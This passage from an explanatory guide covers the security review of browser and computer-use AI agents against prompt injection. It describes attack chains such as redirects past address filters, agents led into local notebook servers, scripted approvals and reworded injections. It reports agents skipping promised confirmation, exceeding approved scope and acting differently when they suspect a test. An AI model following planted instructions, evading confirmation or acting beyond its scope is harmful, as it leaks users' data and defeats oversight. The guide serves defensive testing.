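Hard boundaries cannot block every harmful action, because some look just like the task. If a user asks an agent to reply to a stranger's email, code can confine the agent to the mailbox and fix the recipient, but it cannot check whether the reply reveals too much. Unless the user reads every reply, a model has to make that judgment.

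Soft boundaries can also reduce the number of victims. In the GitLab test, the attack success rate fell from 17% to 8% when the agent's prompt included a warning. Each figure has a margin of error of 8 percentage points, so the difference could be due to chance. If the effect is real, a planted comment that 1,000 agents read would hijack about 80 of them instead of 170. An attacker could partly offset the warning by rewriting the comment, but the extra attempts take work and give the vendor more chances to notice the attack.

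A soft boundary can also stop some attacks that get through a gap in a hard one. With the mislabelled GitLab element, attacks succeeded 6% of the time, compared with 17% for an undefended agent. Nikolić and colleagues suggest that the rate may have been lower because the agent's prompt still included a warning about malicious content.

Lowering the attack success rate helps most when each successful attack does limited damage that the user can undo. It helps much less with a password vault, where an attacker needs to succeed only once.

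## What should a security review check?

A security review should assume that an attacker can fool the model, then check whether code stops the resulting harm. The reviewer specifies the exact version under review, lists the content outsiders can show the agent and the actions the agent can take for the user, and links these into possible attack chains. The reviewer then tests the control that should block each chain.

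Letterbox, a product invented for this example, is a Chrome extension whose agent reads, summarises and sends mail in the user's webmail account. Its desktop helper, a small program, saves attachments to disk and attaches files to replies. Dana, a data analyst, wants to use Letterbox on a laptop where she also runs a notebook server at localhost:8888. She is signed in to the notebook in the same browser. Letterbox's security team has to decide whether to release version 3.2.

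### From a named version to a list of chains

The review has six steps:

1. Record the exact version and configuration.
2. List every input that someone other than the user can write.
3. List the authority the agent holds.
4. Map the sites, files and programs it can reach.
5. Join inputs, routes and authority into attack chains.
6. Test the boundary that should break each chain.

For step 1, the team records every setting and the versions of the extension, the helper, Chrome and the operating system. The model runs on the vendor's servers and can change without a new version of the extension, so the team also records the model's name and the date.

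The team tests the package that users will install, because it may differ from the source code. For AutoGen Studio, Microsoft downloaded the published package and searched all 55 Python files to confirm that the vulnerable MCP code was missing. But Microsoft says both that the search found no mention of /api/mcp and that the published version's login check made an exception for addresses beginning with that text, so anyone relying on the result should repeat the search.

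For step 2, the team works out who can write to each input without Dana's approval. Anyone can send her an email, so strangers can write the subject line, the sender's display name, the message and its attachments. Jones and colleagues also include the layout of the screen and the output of tools, such as error messages and lists of files. For example, when Letterbox's helper lists the attachments it has saved, the model reads some file names that strangers chose.

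Step 3 covers more than the product's advertised features. Letterbox can read and send Dana's mail, which includes login codes for other sites, and the helper can open any file that Dana can. The extension runs in her everyday browser profile, so the team lists every other account she is signed in to there, including the notebook.

A security review should also check debugging tools. Borah (2026) points out in *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model* that one tool in Claude's extension reads network requests and can expose the tokens that keep a user logged in. Borah works for Akto, which sells agent security.

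An agent's authority also tends to grow. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six cyber security agencies in five countries, describes a hypothetical organization that checked its purchasing agent's permissions only when first deploying it. An attacker later takes over a minor tool connected to the agent and uses the agent's broad access to approve payments.

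For step 4, the team compares the programs listening for network connections before and after installing Letterbox. It finds that Letterbox's helper now listens on port 4817, which the documentation doesn't mention. The helper uses this port to serve its settings page, which can preview a file from the disk. The extension reaches the helper through native messaging, Chrome's channel between an extension and an installed program. The review therefore has to cover both the port and native messaging.

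### How Trail of Bits mapped Comet

Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (February 2026) is an example of this kind of mapping. Perplexity hired the security company to test Comet before its launch, and Trail of Bits did the work in April 2025.

The reviewers began with two main trust zones: the user's machine, with its browser profiles, cookies and browsing data, and Perplexity's servers, which held the chats and agent sessions. They then marked the agent's tools as paths between the zones. The agent could fetch web pages, control the browser and search the browsing history, so an attacker who steered it could use those tools to send private data out.

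The reviewers used this map to build five working attacks. In each, the user asked Comet to summarise a page the attacker controlled, and the agent sent the user's Gmail messages to the attacker's server. Most relied on a redirect, in which the agent opened what looked like another page on the attacker's site and was forwarded to Gmail. A filter that checked only the address the agent requested would have missed the visit to Gmail.

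One attack worked only because the reviewers had misspelled words in the planted text. When they corrected the spelling, the agent recognised the text as fraudulent and ignored it. Because a change of a few letters can decide the outcome, a single refusal is very little evidence that an agent will resist similar attacks.

Trail of Bits drew five recommendations from the audit:

- Map the product's trust boundaries and data flows before deployment.
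- Treat system instructions, user input and outside content as separate levels of trust.
- Test regularly against a library of injection techniques, including attacks with several steps.
- Give the agent only the permissions its main function needs.
- Validate and monitor what the model reads, as for any other untrusted input.

Cutting permissions is the most dependable of these, because an agent that cannot open Gmail cannot leak it, whatever the model reads.

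Perplexity's security lead says the audit helped the company close these gaps before launch. The published account gives no retest results or success rates, and all its attacks target Gmail. Zenity later reached local files and localhost pages through Comet. A two-zone map would not show those routes, because the browser, files and local services are all on the user's machine. Trail of Bits may have used a finer map in the full audit. For Letterbox, the team assigns separate zones to the mail site, other websites, the extension, the helper, Dana's files and the notebook server.

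### Two chains through Letterbox

The finer map produces many possible chains. Two of them end in serious harm on Dana's laptop:

| | Notebook chain | Helper chain |
|---|---|---|
| Where it starts | An email from a stranger | A hostile page that Dana opens in an ordinary tab |
| Route | Dana asks for a summary, and planted text sends the agent to the notebook | The page's script connects to port 4817 and requests a file |
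| Authority it uses | Dana's signed-in notebook session | The helper's access to Dana's files |
| Harm | The attacker's code runs in Dana's account | The attacker receives the file |
| Control that should break it | The extension lets the agent open only the mail site | The helper requires a secret key and opens files only in its own folder |
| Result for version 3.2 | Fail | Pass |

The notebook chain follows the pattern of Agent127, and the helper chain resembles AutoJack, except that no agent has to open the page.

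The team tests the notebook chain by replacing the model with a short script that issues the steps an attacker would want, rather than by trying to write a persuasive email. The result then doesn't depend on how good the testers are at writing injections. Zverev and colleagues tested SPIDES in much the same way.

The script first tells the extension to open localhost:8888, and the extension blocks the request. It also blocks a test domain that the team has pointed at the laptop. But Dana's mail site, like many others, routes links in messages through its own redirect page. The extension allows that page because it is on the permitted site, and the page forwards the agent to the notebook. The extension checked the address the agent requested but not the final address, which is the weakness Trail of Bits exploited in Comet.

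For the helper chain, the team loads a test page from another computer and has the page's script connect to port 4817. The helper refuses the connection because the script has no key. The helper creates a new random key each time Dana opens the settings page from the helper's menu, and gives the key only to that page.

That refusal doesn't show whether the folder limit works, because the helper rejected the request before checking the limit. The team therefore repeats the test with a valid key and asks for a file outside the folder. It also places a shortcut to an outside file in the folder and asks for the file through the shortcut. The helper refuses both requests.

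### The table of checks

These checks apply to Letterbox and, with small changes, to other browser and computer-use agents. A tester should use test accounts and dummy files throughout.

| Check | Test | Passing result |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses and redirects | Have the agent open loopback and private-network addresses, a name that resolves to localhost, and a permitted page that redirects to each | Code refuses every one before a request reaches the target |
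| The product's own local services | Connect with no login, from the wrong origin, and with altered parameters, changing one thing at a time | The service refuses each attempt and offers only a fixed set of operations |
| Other local services | Run dummy services on several ports and direct the agent to them | The dummy services record no requests |
| Files | Request a file outside the permitted folder by its path, a file:// address, a shortcut and an upload dialog | Code refuses, and the contents never reach the model |
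| Sessions and stored credentials | Sign in to an unrelated account, unlock a password manager, and direct the agent to both | The agent cannot open either, and no password or token reaches the model |
| Extension and helper interfaces | Send commands from an ordinary page, another extension and another program | The product ignores them all |
| Memory and history | Plant a marked sentence in one task, then start an unrelated one | The sentence is absent or carries a label that stops it from triggering actions, and the user can delete it |
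| Confirmation | Try to approve an action by script, then change an action after the user has approved it | Only the user can approve, and a changed action needs fresh approval |
| Scope with no attacker | Give the agent ordinary tasks that it cannot finish within its limits | The agent stops or asks, and code blocks any step outside the limits |
| Logs | Compare the log with a separate record of network traffic, then have the agent try to edit it | The log shows every action, and the agent cannot change it |
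| Stopping | Press "stop" halfway through a task that uses background tabs and the helper | No new action starts anywhere |
| Revoking access | Remove the product and withdraw its access to the account | Its tokens stop working, and the helper and its port are gone |
| Updates | Start with an old version, then offer the updater an altered package | The old version updates within the promised time, and the updater rejects the altered package |
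| Route for reports | Send a test report to the published security contact | Someone who can reach the developers replies within the promised time |

Agents have also exceeded their scope with no attacker present. In a test that Borah describes, an agent opened a site outside the plan its user had approved. A team therefore needs to test containment both with and without an injection.

### Addresses, local services and files

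The address tests should cover every form of the loopback address, including the IPv6 form. They should also cover a domain name that starts pointing to a different address after a filter has looked it up. To pass, the browser must connect to the same IP address it checked.

An extension can't easily make this check, because Chrome normally gives extensions access to a site's IP address only after it has connected. Letterbox avoids the problem by letting its agent open only sites on an approved list. This suits a mail assistant but not an agent that browses the whole web. For that kind of agent, the browser itself has to check each address.

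The test passes only if no request reaches the target, because some local services act on a single request. If the agent loads a page and the extension then stops it from typing, the harm may already have happened.

A security review should separately test the login, origin check and parameters of every local service that the product installs. An origin check cannot replace the login, because another program on the computer can claim any origin. Microsoft advises developers to treat any parameter that the model's output can influence as if an attacker controlled it. Letterbox's helper should therefore accept "attach this file from the folder" but never the name of a program to run.

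Letterbox's vendor cannot add these protections to Dana's notebook. It can only keep its own agent away from local services. Because the vendor cannot know which services its users run, the tests in the table use dummy services to check that no request arrives, whichever program is listening. They should include a dummy service on port 4817, because an agent that can reach that port could open the helper's settings page as Dana does.

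File access tests should include every tool that can open a file. Blocking file:// addresses does not stop an upload dialog from opening files, nor the helper, which reads the disk without using the browser.

### Sessions and commands from other software

A separate browser profile for the agent makes the session test much easier to pass. Borah recommends keeping email, cloud consoles and source code out of profiles that agents use. Letterbox needs the mailbox, but a profile signed in only to the mailbox would keep the agent out of Dana's other accounts. It would probably also have stopped the notebook chain in version 3.2, because the agent would have reached the notebook's login page. The fix is still necessary, because some local services don't require a login.

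The reviewer also has to list everything that can give the product a command. Borah describes two flaws in Claude's extension that show why this list should include software the vendor didn't write:

- **ShadowPrompt**, which researchers disclosed in March 2026, let any website send the extension prompts as if the user had typed them. The extension accepted prompts from every address ending in claude.ai. One of those addresses hosted another company's CAPTCHA, a test for telling people from programs, and the CAPTCHA had a cross-site scripting flaw.
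- **ClaudeBleed**, from May 2026, let another browser extension give Claude commands even if that extension had asked for no permissions at all.

To catch ShadowPrompt, a reviewer would have had to list every site whose messages the extension trusted and every outside script on those sites. Old files belong on that list too, because the flawed CAPTCHA was an old version. Trusting one exact address that hosts no outside code is safer. A test for ClaudeBleed needs an extension with no permissions, because a reviewer who tries only powerful extensions may assume that their permissions made the attack possible.

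Chrome's native messaging uses a configuration file that names the extensions allowed to start Letterbox's helper. The team checks that the file names only Letterbox and confirms this by trying to start the helper from a second extension.

### Memory and confirmation

Jones and colleagues recommend keeping sessions short, requiring explicit permission before an agent reuses memory from an earlier session, and labeling remembered material with its source.

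To test Letterbox's memory, the team sends Dana's test account an email containing a harmless invented fact, such as a new phone number for a supplier, and asks the agent to summarize the email. The team then restarts the browser and asks the agent to contact the supplier. If the agent uses the number without saying it came from an email, an attacker could plant a false number the same way.

The confirmation test must check who decides when the agent has to ask. Under the Australian Signals Directorate guidance, the system's designers or operators make that decision, never the agent. Jones and colleagues show the risk of leaving it to the agent. They told an agent to fill in a form as soon as possible while a file with the user's name and phone number was visible. The agent had said it would ask for confirmation, but it copied the details into the form and sometimes submitted it without asking.

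A script may also be able to give the approval. According to Borah, the ClaudeBleed researchers sent approvals repeatedly until the extension accepted one. They also rewrote the web page so that Claude misinterpreted what it was approving. Letterbox should therefore show its prompt outside the web page and accept only a click from the user.

Approval must also apply to one exact action. In the Letterbox test, Dana approves a reply to a colleague, and the team changes the recipient before the extension sends it. The extension should refuse to send until she approves the new recipient. Jones and colleagues describe a related weakness in desktop agents that work from screenshots. The screen can change between the screenshot and the click, so the agent may click a payment button where the screenshot showed a harmless one. A tester can reproduce this with a page that swaps its buttons after a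 short delay.

### Logs, stopping and repair

After an attack, the log may be the only way to distinguish the agent's actions from Dana's, because both use the same session with the mail service. Each entry should record the action, the destination, the content that led to it and whether the user approved it. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance recommends giving agents no write access to logs and having a person review any request to delete them. It also advises organisations to compare agents' reports with independent monitoring, which would reveal actions that the product did not record.

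Borah goes further and recommends logging every prompt, tool call and returned result. For Letterbox, that would create a second copy of Dana's mail, including her login codes. Jones and colleagues warn that even a model's written reasoning can reveal file names and private plans. The team could store the details needed for an investigation, remove passwords and codes, and restrict access to what remains.

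The review should check that the "stop" button halts all ongoing work instead of only closing the chat. In the test, the tester presses the button while Letterbox is sending ten approved replies and the helper is saving attachments. Replies already sent cannot be recalled, but Letterbox should send no more and the helper should stop saving attachments.

The review should test revoking access separately, because removing an extension from Chrome doesn't necessarily remove its desktop helper or cancel a token on the vendor's servers. Dana would also need to undo changes made during an attack, such as a new forwarding rule in her mailbox. Letterbox's log should make those changes easy to find. The joint guidance recommends that organisations rehearse how they would detect, contain and recover from a compromised agent, and that developers provide a way to return to an earlier working version.

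Letting users go back to an earlier version conflicts with security updates if that version has a known flaw. Letterbox could let users go back only to versions with no known flaws. The extension and the helper update separately, so the team tests each new extension with the previous helper and each new helper with the previous extension.

### The release decision

The team blocks version 3.2 because one email could lead to the attacker's code running on Dana's laptop. Its rule is that, before release, a hard boundary must break any chain that ends with an attacker running code, stealing credentials or stealing data on a large scale. A soft boundary is enough if the chain's harm is small and the user can undo it.

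In version 3.3, the extension sets a rule that Chrome applies to every page load in the agent's tab, including redirects. It also checks the tab's current address each time the agent reads or types. The team repeats all the address tests, and the dummy services record no requests. The team then searches the code for any other way the agent could open a page.

One serious attack chain remains, in which a planted email could cause the agent to copy private messages into a reply to the attacker. Letterbox cannot block this by restricting websites, because sending mail is part of its job. Dana has to approve each message in a window that shows the recipient, the full text and any attachments. She could still approve a leak by mistake, and nobody can recall the message afterwards.

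Under the team's rule, this chain would block the release if the agent could copy the whole mailbox or a login code. The team therefore makes two more changes in code. When the agent drafts a reply, the extension gives it only the conversation it is answering. The extension also withholds all mail from senders on a list of login and password-reset services. The list will miss some senders, but a code in a missed email could reach an attacker only if the agent were replying in the same conversation. The worst remaining leak is one conversation that the attacker is already part of and, in most cases, has mostly seen.

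The team releases version 3.3 with the desktop helper turned off by default and publishes two claims:

- No email or web page can make the agent open a page outside the mail site.
- No web page can make the helper return a file.

Both apply only to the tested versions and settings. The team doesn't claim that the agent always summarises mail correctly or ignores planted instructions. Dana can use Letterbox on the laptop that runs her notebook server, because the agent's limits don't depend on what else is running there.

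### What OWASP and official guidance leave out

OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of common software security risks, published a list for agents in December 2025. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, introduce its ten categories. Most of them correspond to checks in the table above:

| OWASP category | Nearest checks |
|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | All of them, since each assumes that an attacker can redirect the agent |
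| Tool misuse | Addresses, files, other local services |
| Identity and privilege abuse | Sessions and stored credentials, revoking access |
| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Updates, and outside code on sites the extension trusts |
| Unexpected code execution | The product's own local services, other local services |
| Memory and context poisoning | Memory and history |
| Insecure inter-agent communication | Extension and helper interfaces, in part |
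| Cascading failures | None |
| Human-agent trust exploitation | Confirmation |
| Rogue agents | Scope with no attacker, logs, stopping |

The OWASP list is broader in some ways. Letterbox has a single agent, so its review doesn't test whether an error can spread from one agent to another. A product with several agents would need that test.

None of the ten titles mentions local services. AutoJack would fit under unexpected code execution. Agent127 would fit under tool misuse, which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises as agents misusing legitimate tools because of ambiguous prompts, excessive privileges or poisoned inputs. But a reviewer working only from the titles could consider every category without listing the programs on the user's computer.

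The security company Aikido reports that OWASP also introduces a principle of "least agency", which means giving an agent only as much autonomy as a safe, limited task requires. This adds to the older principle of least privilege, which limits access. For example, Letterbox might need access to Dana's whole mailbox to find a message, but it doesn't need the freedom to send one without asking.

The six-agency guidance announced on 1 May by CISA (2026), the US cyber security agency, is more specific about controls. It recommends that agents and services prove their identities to each other with certificates whenever they communicate. That would protect the helper's port but not Dana's notebook, which the agent reaches through her own browser, using her session. The guidance does not discuss localhost, perhaps because it is written for governments, critical infrastructure operators and industry,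 whose agents often run on servers.

The six agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data. Taken literally, this would rule out Letterbox for most work mailboxes. A company that allows it anyway accepts more risk than the guidance recommends and should record why.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has no finished guidance on security controls for agents. Its main catalogue of controls, SP 800-53, applies to computer systems in general, and NIST plans "overlays" that adapt it to particular kinds of AI. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) found that most organisations that responded to a NIST request for information, including Amazon and Microsoft, wanted such additions rather than a separate framework for agents.

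In October 2026, NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, listed overlays for single agents and for groups of agents only as proposals. The available drafts were a concept paper from August 2025 and an outline for predictive AI, which covers systems that make forecasts or classifications, not agents that use a browser. The page took its current name that month, after an executive order told US agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

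## How much can attack tests prove?

Attack tests can prove that an agent is vulnerable, but not that it is safe. An attack success rate applies only to the attacks, agent version and conditions that the testers chose.

### What an attack success rate counts

The same attack test can produce very different success rates depending on whether testers count tries or scenarios. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 describes a test in which an automated attacker had 200 tries in each of 14 computer-use scenarios. With no added safeguards, 0.54% of the tries succeeded, or about 15 out of 2,800. All the successes were in one scenario, so the rate by scenario was 7%, or one in 14.

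A reader also needs to know:

- Whether the rate counts agents that attempted the attacker's goal or only those that completed it. An agent that tries to upload a private file but cannot find the upload button is under the attacker's control, even though no file has leaked.
- What the attacker knew, such as the user's request, and whether the attacker could practise on the test scenarios.
- How many tries the attacker had, and whether one success was enough.
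- Which safeguards were on, and how the simulated user answered requests for approval.

The number of tries alone can greatly change the result of an attack test. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one try, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100.

### RedTeamCUA: from a web page to the operating system

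*RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports the main experiment on attacks that start on a website and do their damage on the user's computer. The researchers gave each agent an Ubuntu desktop in a virtual machine, connected to private copies of three web services: a file-sharing site (OwnCloud), a forum modelled on Reddit and a workplace chat (RocketChat). An agent could delete system files there without hurting anyone, and the researchers could reset the machine after each run.

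The researchers wrote nine ordinary tasks in which the agent finds instructions online and carries them out, such as installing a piece of software. They combined these with 24 attacker goals, which involved stealing files, deleting or altering data, stopping a service, or filling the disk. The user's request could be vague or detailed, and the attacker's planted text could be plain language or code, so each of the 216 combinations had four versions, making 864 tests in total.

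The attacker could write only where ordinary users can, in a forum comment, a chat message or a shared file, and could not see the user's request. However, the researchers always planted text that suited the user's task. The results therefore show what happens once an agent reaches such text, but not how often an agent would reach it.

In the main test, the agent started on the page with the planted text, because weaker agents often failed to reach it. A script then checked whether the harm had occurred, for example whether a file was gone. Separately, the researchers used GPT-4o to judge from the record of each run whether the agent had attempted the attacker's goal. They ran each test three times and counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once.

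| Agent | Model or product released | Attempted the attacker's goal | Completed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 92.5% | 66.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer-use version | February 2025 | 64.4% | 42.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | 64.3% | 41.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 59.0% | 39.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer-use version | October 2024 | 74.4% | 31.2% |
| OpenAI's Operator, user approves everything | January 2025 | 47.8% | 30.9% |
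| OpenAI's Operator, user stops the attack when asked | January 2025 | 14.1% | 7.6% |

An attack counted as successful if it worked in at least one of three runs, so the 42.9% success rate against Claude 3.7 Sonnet means that attacks succeeded in between 14.3% and 42.9% of individual runs.

The gap between attempts and completed attacks mostly reflects the agents' limited skill. On the forum, GPT-4o attempted 88% of the attacks that aimed to steal files and completed none of them. A test that counted only completed harm would have made GPT-4o look safe against theft. The two Operator rows show how much a result can depend on the user, since the 7.6% applies only if the user refuses every time Operator asks for approval during an attack.

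Liao and colleagues then had agents start from the beginning of the task and navigate to the page themselves. They used the 50 tests in which attacks had succeeded most often. All 50 attacks had worked on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's computer-use version when it started on the page, but half worked when it started from the beginning. It failed to reach the planted text 15 times.

Newer models were better at navigating. The attack success rate rose to 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) and 83% for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), though the 83% figure covers only 46 of the tests. The rate fell to 50% for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), which recognised the planted text as an attack in 25 tests and completed the attack in the other 25. A more capable agent is therefore more dangerous unless it also gets better at recognising attacks. These rates come from hand-picked attacks, so they are a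 poor guide to how often an average planted comment would succeed.

### Results from 2026

Anthropic has published the most detailed results for recent models. VentureBeat, in its coverage of the Claude Opus 4.8 system card, writes that other developers do not break their results down by type of environment in this way. The results for Claude Opus 5 with extended thinking, a setting in which the model reasons before answering, were as follows:

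| Environment | Tries per scenario | Without added safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% of tries, 13 of 40 scenarios | 0.18% of tries, 4 of 40 scenarios |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.54% of tries, 1 of 14 scenarios | 0.25% of tries, 1 of 14 scenarios |
| Browser | 10 | 3.70% of tries, 11 of 129 scenarios | No successes in 129 scenarios |

In the computer-use test, the attacker practised directly on the test scenarios. In the coding test, it practised on that test's scenarios with earlier models. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually lack these advantages. The browser test used attacks by professional testers, in scenarios that had not appeared in the model's training.

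The Decoder based its headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, on the zero in the last row. That result is for "auto mode", Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards, which combines a scan of incoming content with a classifier that can block the agent's actions. Users who leave auto mode off still get the scan, but Anthropic gives no browser result for the scan alone.

The improvement over earlier models is large. On the same browser test without safeguards, 31.5% of tries succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8. In February, according to VentureBeat, a single try against Claude Opus 4.6 on a graphical desktop worked 17.8% of the time. The rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th try, or 57.1% with safeguards. The same model withstood all 200 tries in a restricted coding environment, so a good result in one environment is weak evidence of safety in another.

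Anthropic ran 1,130 attacks from a public competition against its own models and other companies' models. With up to 15 tries, an attacker had a 2.0% chance of success against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks were fixed and did not adapt to each model. Anthropic also ran the comparison itself, so a rival might dispute the set-up.

Independent results for the newest models are scarce. The security company PromptArmor claims in *FrontierBreach* that it successfully attacked frontier models from every provider in simulated office work. The company has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses, but its claim is a reason not to treat the problem as solved.

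Anthropic has since released Claude Opus 5.5. Its *System Card* (2026), from September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test, but says the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed in November. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), both expressed suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict, since a model may be more careful when it suspects a test.

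Testers can reduce this problem by making the test look real. Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes a synthetic web that the company built for Chrome's auto browse feature. When the agent opens YouTube's real address, for example, a proxy delivers a simulated site instead. Each run starts from the same clean state, so one attack cannot affect the next.

### Harm from ordinary requests

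An agent can also do harm when nobody has planted an instruction for it. Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* with OS-BLIND, a set of 300 desktop tasks in which the user's request is harmless but carrying it out causes damage. In 159 tasks, the danger is already on the screen, such as an attacker's phishing page that asks for a password. In the other 141, the danger comes from the agent's own actions, such as sending an outsider a document that contains confidential login details.

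The researchers counted a task as harmful if the agent caused actual damage in at least one of three runs. Opening a phishing page did not count unless the agent also entered personal information. By this measure, Claude Opus 4.5 did harm in 48.0% of the tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 73.0% and every open-source agent tested in more than 90%. All these models are from 2025 or early 2026, and the results may not hold for newer ones.

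Ding and colleagues also report an attempt rate, but it is not comparable with RedTeamCUA's. They count a task as attempted if the agent went ahead without explicitly refusing in at least one run. An agent that accepted the request and then avoided the danger would have attempted the task by their definition, but not by RedTeamCUA's.

When the Claude models refused, they nearly always did so at the first step, and rarely reconsidered later. Dividing the work between models made this worse, because entering a username looks harmless to a model that hasn't been told what the login is for. With GPT-5 planning the task and Sonnet 4.5 carrying out one small piece at a time, the rate rose from 73.0% to 92.7%.

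To test this explanation, the researchers took 43 tasks that Sonnet 4.5, on its own, had refused three times in a row. When they gave it the same tasks as lists of small steps, it did harm in 79.1% of them. But it also did harm in 12 of the 43 (27.9%) when they repeated the original requests, so three refusals in a row were poor evidence that it would refuse again.

On 50 tasks in which Opus 4.5 had done harm every time, telling the model to look for harmful actions halved the rate of harm. A separate monitoring system, MirrorGuard, cut one open-source agent's rate of harm on those tasks from 100% to 24%, but it refused 17 of 36 ordinary tasks in another test.

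### Working out the risk

Suppose testers run 300 independent trials and no attack succeeds. If the true success rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 1%, so the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives approximately the same limit.

For the 129 browser scenarios in which no attack on Opus 5 in auto mode succeeded, the upper limit is about 2.3%. Counting all 1,290 tries would lower it to 0.23%, but that assumes the ten tries in each scenario were independent. They probably weren't, so 2.3% is the safer figure.

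The risk from a 1% attack success rate grows with use. If an agent meets 100 independent attacks and each has a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* also describes a 1% rate in Anthropic's browser tests as a meaningful risk. An agent that passed all 300 trials could still have a 1% rate, so a heavy user could face a better-than-even chance of a successful attack.

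For an attack chain, the rates of the separate steps multiply. Take a web page that tries to reach a notebook server through an agent, and suppose that:

1. the planted text hijacks the agent 10% of the time
2. a hijacked agent reaches the notebook 50% of the time
3. the attacker's code then runs 80% of the time

The whole chain succeeds 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.80 = 4% of the time. Over 50 independent exposures, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.96⁵⁰, or about 87%.

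The second and third rates must come from runs in which the earlier steps succeeded. If testers measure each step separately under different conditions, multiplying the rates may give the wrong result. For instance, the planted text that best hijacks the agent may also be the most likely to make it open the notebook.

### Why an attacker can beat these figures

These calculations assume that every exposure is an independent draw with the same chance of success, but real results don't fit that assumption. In the browser test without safeguards, 3.70% of tries succeeded against Opus 5. If the tries had been independent, ten tries per scenario would have broken about 31% of the scenarios, or 40 of the 129, but they broke 11. A few scenarios were easy to attack and most were very hard. Similarly, Opus 4.5's 4.7% rate for a single try would imply about 99% after 100 independent tries, but the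 measured figure was 63%.

The calculation can overstate the danger from repeating a random mix of attacks when some work much better than others. But an attacker can practise on their own copy of the agent first, as Zenity Labs did with Comet, and send only the attack that works best.

Suppose an attacker writes 200 different messages, each with a 0.5% chance of working reliably. The chance that at least one works reliably is about 63%. If one does, the attacker sends it to everyone, and each victim's risk is then far higher than 0.5%.

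Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes how researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH used a system called PIPETTE to train small models to resist prompt injection. Ready-made attacks then succeeded in less than 0.5% of tries on average, while attackers who rewrote their text about 250 times succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the researchers had picked those 40 tasks as known weak spots, but rewriting did find openings that the ready-made attacks had missed.

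Running more attacks doesn't necessarily solve this, because many of them may be the same trick in different words. In the same experiment, the researchers used two automated tools to attack a small model, then trained it separately on each tool's successful attacks, 7,132 from one and 4,282 from the other. In three of the four set-ups, the model trained on the larger set did worse against new attacks. At its worst, 19 of 40 succeeded against it, compared with 11 of 40 against the other model, though this was a small test.

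The 300 trials in the earlier calculation may therefore contain only a few different attacks. If they are 300 rewordings of three attacks, they may provide little more evidence about other attacks than three trials would.

### What a hard boundary changes

A verified hard boundary can block a step in the attack chain. If code stops the agent from opening any local address, the second rate in the notebook example falls from 50% to zero. Even an attacker whose planted text hijacks the agent every time then has a success rate of 1 × 0 × 0.80 = 0.

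Improving the model has a weaker effect. If better training cuts the first rate from 10% to 1%, the chain succeeds 0.4% of the time, and the risk over 50 exposures falls from 87% to about 18%. That helps against attackers who don't adapt, but if an attacker finds a message that always gets past the model, the model no longer provides any protection and the chain succeeds 40% of the time.

The risk is zero only if the boundary has no gap, such as a redirect that the code fails to check. If a reviewer thinks there is a 5% chance that an attacker can get around the block, the risk through that chain is at most 5%, however many malicious pages the agent reads, because reading more pages doesn't make a gap more likely to exist. But if there is a gap, every user of that version has it, and one published attack could affect them all.

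More trials against the model would reduce that 5% only slightly. A review like Letterbox's, which replaced the model with a script and searched the code for other routes, would reduce it more.

### What success rates are still good for

Success rates remain useful for comparing two versions of a product under the same conditions. In Anthropic's account of its browser defences, an adaptive attacker succeeded in 8.0% of its attacks on Opus 4.5 with no safeguards, 7.6% with the old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. Each figure is based on roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts. The drop from 8.0% to 7.6% could be chance, but the drop to 1.4% is much too large for that. Without the test, Anthropic might not have known how little its old safeguards protected this model.

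Such a comparison works only if the testers change one thing at a time. Turning on extended thinking lowered the success rate of attacks against Opus 4.8 from 17.4% to 7.0% in coding but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser. A team that changed both the model and this setting could easily attribute a change in the success rate to the wrong one.

Attack success rates can also help catch regressions, meaning protections that an update has accidentally weakened. A team can keep all the attacks that have worked and rerun them before each release. Any old attack that works again reveals a definite problem. But if they all fail, the agent may only have learned to recognise those particular attacks, so the team also needs new ones, preferably from testers who can adapt their attacks to the current version.

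The team should also measure completed tasks, because an agent that refuses everything would have an attack success rate of zero. Help Net Security reports that PromptGuard, a detector that discards suspicious documents, blocked slightly more attacks than PIPETTE in one test, but the agent using PromptGuard finished the user's task only 16.19% of the time.

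## How have vendors handled reports of these attacks?

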